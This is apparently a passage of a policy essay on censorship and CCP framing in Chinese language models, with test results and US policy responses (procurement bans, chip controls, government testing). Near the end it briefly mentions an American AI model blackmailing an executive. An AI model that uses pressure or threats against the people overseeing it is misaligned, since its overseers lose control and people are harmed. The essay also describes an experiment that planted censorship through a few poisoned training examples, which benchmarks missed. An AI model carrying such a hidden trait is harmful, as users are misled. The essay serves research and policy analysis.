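Newer models show much larger differences between languages than Pan and Xu found. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a research institute on Asia in Bratislava, tested four Chinese models in April 2026 with the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities. Claude scored how far each answer drifted from the country in the question towards China or the CCP's official positions. The table gives the share of answers that drifted substantially on the ten most sensitive topics, with CAISI's scores for comparison.

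| Test | Model | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEIAS, answers diverted to China | Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| The same | DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| The same | GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| The same | Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| CAISI, CCP talking points | Kimi K2 Thinking | 7% | about 26% |

Censored Chinese text could explain the language gap, but political post-training done mostly in Chinese would produce the same pattern, and a developer that has to satisfy a Chinese regulator has good reason to train that way. Naseh and colleagues suggest something similar for R1, which censored 99.6% of their questions in Chinese translation, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The gap therefore can't separate the effects of training data from those of deliberate intervention as clearly as Pan and Xu's argument requires.

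Two other tests gave different results on the gap between languages. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots gave almost identical answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin, across about 30 topics. Because these were chatbots, filters may have evened out the differences between languages. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's legislature, put ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty to 17 models. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge the self-government and sovereignty of the Republic of China (Taiwan) and contain no CCP formula such as "inalienable part". DeepSeek Chat did worse in English, passing one question compared with five in Chinese. R1 passed none in either language.

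DeepSeek Chat passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English, and there were no cases of the reverse. Ko takes this as a sign of deliberate propaganda for foreigners, while calling the idea speculative. Four questions are too few to support it. If each were equally likely to go either way, all four would point in the same direction one time in eight. Ko also wrote the Chinese questions in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, which may have drawn more Taiwanese answers. All six Chinese models failed the benchmark, but so did nine of the eleven Western ones, since only a perfect score in both languages counted as a pass. Mistral's model did worse than the Chinese MiniMax M2. In the Oversight Board study that Fortune describes, ten models, most of them American, refused on average 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries with restrictive speech laws, and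 14% of those involving freer countries.

More importantly, CEIAS found that the slant extends to questions unrelated to China. When asked in English how Australia views the international order, Kimi began with Australia and then turned to peaceful development "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China". On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to CCP messaging in about a third of its English answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, regardless of which country the question named. Answers on food and geography were normal except for Taiwan, where even a question about cuisine could prompt a statement of China's claim to the island.

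This is the best public evidence that the censorship spreads beyond what the regulations require, and it gives some support to Clark's claim about values. But it doesn't show a general preference for authoritarian rule. The models recited slogans about China instead of discussing Estonia or Australia, and a model that favoured repression would presumably have defended the repression. Qwen and GLM seldom did this in English, though the same law applies to their developers. The test is also limited because CEIAS ran each question only once in each language, used an intermediary that may add its own instructions, and relied on a single AI judge.

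An experiment by Naseh and colleagues suggests how such spillover can arise. They added 30 of R1's canned answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and trained a small Qwen model on the mixture. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and began to censor other Chinese topics that the added examples had not covered. Its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so a developer checking only those scores would have missed the censorship.

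### Models built from Chinese models

In July 2026 the founder of the AI company CTGT, posting as cgorlla, reported in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* that DeepSeek's censorship did not carry over through distillation. CTGT had used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It then tested the teacher and student models on 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair matched a Chinese subject with a similar non-Chinese one, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine, to separate censorship about China from a general reluctance to discuss atrocities. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores closely matched a sample of 96 human scores. In the core political pairs, V4 Flash had a gap of about 45 points between the Chinese and non-Chinese prompts. Every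 student's result was within one point of that of the model it started from.

CTGT's finding that the censorship did not transfer is sound but narrow. The training data was about finance and contained nothing sensitive about China, and one commenter asked whether the result was "rather self evident". CTGT was testing for subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data. Earlier experiments found this mainly when both models started from the same weights, and CTGT's two models did not. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, notes that CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. The headline overstates the result, because the student was an American model that had never had the censorship. The result suits CTGT, which sells distilled models to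 regulated businesses, some of them nervous about anything Chinese, although the models it ships do not use Chinese ones. CTGT published its prompts and code.

The China Media Project, a non-profit that studies Chinese media, reached a much gloomier conclusion in February 2026. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some that other developers had built on top of Chinese models, and found none "completely free of Chinese information guidance". This guidance, a policy that dates from the aftermath of Tiananmen (China Media Project, 2025), involves more than refusals. CEIAS reports that when the group got Qwen3 to produce the rules it followed for questions about China, these included "Keep the answer positive and constructive". For the United States, Kenya and Belgium, the rules were to be neutral and objective. A model's account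 of its own rules may be unreliable, but a test that counts only refusals would miss answers written to those rules.

The two findings are compatible because "built from a Chinese model" covers two different procedures. CTGT started with American weights and trained them on DeepSeek's answers to teach finance. A developer who modifies Qwen or DeepSeek starts with the Chinese weights and keeps whatever further training doesn't change. *Six misconceptions about large language models* mentions modified versions of R1 that answer political questions without refusing and perform about as well as before. Colville and colleagues found that such "uncensored" versions still gave guided answers, so removing the refusals evidently does not remove the framing.

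The studies also set different standards. CTGT's judges looked for a measurable gap between matched answers, while Colville and colleagues read the answers for propaganda techniques. Close reading can find a subtle slant that a numerical score would miss, but "none completely free" is a demanding test because a few guided answers are enough to fail it. The test also needs an American comparison, because many Western models failed Ko's benchmark. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, a government body that counters foreign influence campaigns, funded the Colville report. That doesn't discredit the findings, but the agency has as clear an interest in the subject as CTGT does.

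CTGT plans to try a Chinese teacher with a Chinese student next, the pairing in which its founder thinks transfer is most likely. DeepSeek did something close to this in 2025, when it released six small models, four based on Qwen and two on Llama, trained on about 800,000 examples from R1. Naseh and colleagues found that these models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the 10,030 questions, and that the Qwen versions censored barely more than the Llama ones. Qiu and colleagues cite the same paper as showing a much higher censorship rate in distilled models, which its own figures contradict. The low rates cover only refusals and canned statements, so R1's framing may still have carried over. Together with the Taiwan experiment, these rates suggest that the most important factor in distillation is whether the training examples include political answers, which a developer can check before training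 begins.

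## Policies argued from the evidence

The US government has restricted Chinese AI in several ways since 2025, but seldom mainly because of censorship. Lawmakers have mostly cited data security, hacking and computing power, and several of their measures would make just as much sense if DeepSeek's chatbot discussed Tiananmen freely.

### Bans on government use

In April 2025 the House committee recommended ten measures, the last of which was for the federal government to stop buying Chinese AI models and keep them off its devices. The committee cited national security and China's strategy of capturing the market with cheap open models.

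At the June hearing, Krishnamoorthi announced a bill along these lines, the No Adversarial AI Act, which he was introducing with the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar. He argued for it entirely on data security grounds. "The U.S. Government should not be sending our data to China, full stop," he said, according to the transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and he displayed the part of DeepSeek's privacy policy about storing information on Chinese servers. Clark said the bill sounded sensible, though Anthropic would want to read the details. ExecutiveGov reports that the bill would require a federal council to publish a list of AI from companies linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and ban executive agencies from using anything on it. Moolenaar argued instead that government systems "cannot be powered by tools built to serve authoritarian interests",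 as quoted in TechRadar's *New bill could see DeepSeek and Chinese AI models banned*.

The data argument works for DeepSeek's hosted service, but an agency that runs the open weights on its own servers doesn't have to send DeepSeek anything. The bill lists models by developer, so it would ban those copies too, and justifying that also requires something like Moolenaar's argument. The censorship evidence partly supports that argument. R1 gives canned statements on Taiwan even without DeepSeek's filter, which is a good reason to keep it away from anyone who briefs officials on Asia, but a much weaker reason to keep a Chinese model from sorting forms.

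Congress has enacted narrower bans through the annual defence bill, which has carried most successful federal AI legislation since late 2022 (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). The bill for fiscal year 2026 became law in December 2025. One provision prohibits DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' systems (AGORA database of AI laws, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*). Another restricts "covered artificial intelligence": AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer and High Flyer's associates, and from a wider class of companies that are on certain lists or subject to foreign influence (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*). The law firm Freshfields, in *AI supply chain and security*, says the restrictions also apply to contractors' work for defence or intelligence agencies,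 and compares them to the 2019 ban on Huawei equipment.

These provisions target models based on who made them rather than how they answer. A ban based on censorship would have named Moonshot AI as well as DeepSeek, because Moonshot's Kimi models did about as badly or worse in the tests. It might have exempted some of Alibaba's Qwen models, at least for work in English.

In November 2026 the same committee made further recommendations in a joint report with the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The report's five findings concern how widely companies use the models, how cheap they are, what they derive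 from American models, how Beijing supports them, and how their behaviour and security may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. None of the findings' headings mentions censorship.

The two chairmen's foreword relies on the history of Huawei and ZTE rather than on censorship. The two companies' cheap equipment spread through American phone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is only partly apt, because network equipment depends on its maker for updates and repairs, while a downloaded model can run for years without contact with its developer. The chairmen reply that a model is harder to remove, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that don't disclose its origin. Their warning that a company adopting a model also brings in the developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices" is close to Clark's claim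 about values. The tests support this warning for political topics, but there is hardly any public evidence either way for customer service and inventory, two of the uses the committees investigated.

### Export controls on chips

Clark and the House committee both put export controls first. The committee wanted to extend them to more chips, to chipmaking equipment and to computing power that Chinese companies rent remotely. It also wanted chips that can verify their own location, and rewards for people who report smuggling. Clark told the hearing that the competition "fundamentally runs on compute", meaning the processing power needed to train and run models.

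Clark made the case most fully in his written answers that September. He objected to the government's decision to license Nvidia's H20 chip for sale to China, citing an estimate that the H20 runs trained models about 20% faster than the H100, which was already under export controls. Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s in the first quarter of 2025. He also noted that DeepSeek's founder had admitted to a fourfold disadvantage in computing power, and that DeepSeek had reportedly delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

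Chip controls would not reduce censorship, because making a model censor takes very little computing power, as the Taiwan experiment by Naseh and colleagues showed. With half as many chips, DeepSeek would release weaker models that gave the same replies about June 1989. Censorship does give people a reason to care which country has the better models, but that reason is only as strong as the claim that AI encodes authoritarian values. Someone who rejects that claim can still support the controls because of hacking or military uses.

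The United States still bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the controls to remote access, as the House committee had asked 19 months earlier. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users, and that chip sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, need extra licences. Congress has been slower to act. MeriTalk reported that lawmakers omitted from the 2026 defence bill the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling abroad.

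Whether the controls preserve an American lead is a separate question. Clark wrote that R1 had temporarily cut the lead from 18 months to six. In testimony to the same House committee, Mahmood (2026) cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had lagged by seven months on average since 2023. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee argued that even a six-month lead could no longer be safely assumed in cybersecurity. An American developer had found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Beijing company, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees attribute much of China's progress to distillation of American models, which chip controls don't prevent.

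### Testing foreign models

The censorship evidence supports government testing more directly than any other policy, because a buyer can't discover a slant by reading a model's weights. Clark asked Congress to authorise CAISI permanently and to give it specialists and access to classified computing, but even here his concern wasn't censorship. When Representative Haley Stevens asked him in writing about the risk of Chinese companies turning American open models into "vehicles for censorship, surveillance, or AI-enabled disinformation", he discussed biological weapons and DeepSeek's lack of a published safety framework and didn't mention censorship.

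In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for alignment with CCP talking points and censorship, and to publish the results where appropriate. CAISI published scores for DeepSeek and Kimi within months.

Regular public testing would also help check the more sweeping claims. CNAS (2026), a Washington defence think tank, warned that the spread of Chinese AI would "embed CCP ideology" in foreign systems "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The Washington Times (2026) quotes the same study as finding that ideological alignment with the CCP "is deepening with every new model". The published tests don't show that. Kimi K2 Thinking went along with about as many talking points in Chinese as R1-0528, which was half a year older, and CEIAS found much less drift in Qwen 3.5 than in Kimi or DeepSeek. CNAS also urged the government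 to publish risk assessments of advanced Chinese systems, which would be useful whether or not alignment is deepening.

A government that grades models on their politics can be accused of doing what it criticizes Beijing for. CAISI has to decide which statements count as CCP talking points and which of them are misleading, and it belongs to a department run by a political appointee. Its scores are less coercive than China's rules, because an American company can ignore them, while a Chinese company whose chatbot gives forbidden answers has to retrain it and can lose the right to offer it. But the difference is smaller when the government uses political scores to decide what to buy. The same Action Plan told federal agencies to contract only with developers whose models are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias", and an official has to decide what that means.

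Clark's reason for keeping tests secret is a good one for questions about pathogens but weaker for political questions, because outsiders can't tell whether a secret test of political bias is itself biased. CAISI could publish most of its political questions and hold back a few to catch cheating. It could also test whether American models repeat the US government's talking points, which would make the charge of hypocrisy much harder to support.

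### American alternatives and disclosure

The claim that Chinese models spread Beijing's values around the world depends on how much people use them, and the usage data are poor. The clearest recent figure comes from OpenRouter, the marketplace that Promptfoo used to test R1. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Chinese models took the top three places there in October 2026, measured by tokens, the small units of text that models process. This ranking measures use rather than downloads, but it covers only traffic through one intermediary, whose customers are largely developers comparing prices. It excludes people who go straight to ChatGPT or Claude and companies that run Chinese weights on their own machines.

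Download counts don't measure how much a model is used. A hobbyist who downloads Qwen and never opens it adds one to the count, and so does a company that downloads it once and uses it to serve millions of customers. This is why the House Homeland Security Committee could find both that Chinese models are "already widely used across the American economy" and that much of the use is hard to track.

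The known uses of Chinese models are varied. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service agent, though it told Reuters that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models". Cursor, a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and the delivery company DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, uses a Qwen model that it says it "substantially retrained" for accuracy and neutrality. A federal website also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Few people using these services will ask about Tiananmen. Cursor's users might have more reason to worry if the effect that CrowdStrike found in code written by R1 also exists in Kimi, which CrowdStrike did not test.

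Companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The committees concluded that the United States has no open-weight model that competes at the same price and performance, despite releases from Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese labs "the global default for open-weight AI" and proposes a safe harbour for American developers who publish weights. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

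This is a better answer to censorship than a ban, at least outside government. It gives companies that need cheap weights an alternative, and it helps users in countries where an American ban doesn't apply. It works only if the American models are less slanted, and the failures of Western models on Ko's Taiwan questions suggest that being American doesn't guarantee this.

The Treasury and the White House science office have also discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, which Reuters describes as a "name and shame" campaign. Moolenaar welcomed the idea. The censorship evidence supports disclosure fairly well, because people usually can't tell when a product is built on Qwen or DeepSeek. But a label reading only "contains Chinese AI" would be crude. CTGT's financial model learned from DeepSeek without picking up its censorship, while the China Media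 Project found official framing in models whose developers advertised them as uncensored. A useful notice would state which weights the product contains, how the company modified them and whether anyone tested the result. The committees' proposed AI bill of materials, a list of a product's components, is closer to this.

### Winning the race

Clark qualified his conclusion that America must win the AI race, telling the hearing that victory was "a necessary, but not sufficient, achievement" and that "we have to get safety right". Another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, described two races. He wanted America to win the first, a contest with China for commercial and military advantage. The second is the race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which he called "humanity against time". If uncontrollable systems looked imminent, he said,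 Washington should consider a narrow dialogue with Beijing about limiting the risks, provided the two sides could verify what they agreed.

DeepSeek's refusals give this conclusion less support than speakers at the hearing assumed. American companies had the best models throughout 2025 and 2026, and Chinese models spread anyway because they cost less. A wider American lead would not change that or remove the weights people have already downloaded. The stronger argument is that an American who gets a canned answer from DeepSeek can now ask another chatbot, but would lose that remedy if every good model came from companies that answer to Beijing. This is a serious reason to make sure competitive models exist outside China, but America doesn't have to finish first, since a strong French or Japanese model would serve the purpose as well.

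The committees' own findings also complicate the idea of two rival sets of values. If they are right that Chinese developers took many of their models' abilities from American models, then the Chinese models are partly a product of both societies. That might help explain why Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese models answered moral surveys more like Americans. Mahmood's wording fits this better than Clark's, because Mahmood accused China of taking American capabilities and subverting them "for the CCP's authoritarian ends", which concerns what a government does with AI.

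The usual criticism of racing is that it rewards speed over care. Representative Dusty Johnson put this to the witnesses, and they disagreed. Clark saw no conflict so far, comparing safety research to the seat belts and airbags that help to sell cars. Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, thought that too much concern for safety could "absolutely" slow America down, and he worried more about that. If Mahnken is right, the case for racing is also a case against the safety work that Clark said victory required. The AI that Clark described blackmailing an executive was an American model, and its country's superior values would not help much if nobody could control it. Clark answered that "we can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China". That is a reasonable point about access and oversight, but it also makes Beall's dialogue look more necessary.

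So far the administration has not banned Chinese models. In July 2026 officials were weighing procurement limits and security warnings to discourage their use, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of an Axios story. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which restricts American dealings with foreign companies. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the department had not listed any open-weight developers over distillation. President Trump had a trade truce to protect, and his administration generally opposes regulating AI.

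There is also a practical objection to a ban. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Zhipu is already on the Entity List, but anyone can still download its latest model. The House committees cite break-ins at South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A ban would not have stopped that attacker, though it could keep Qwen out of Airbnb's customer service.
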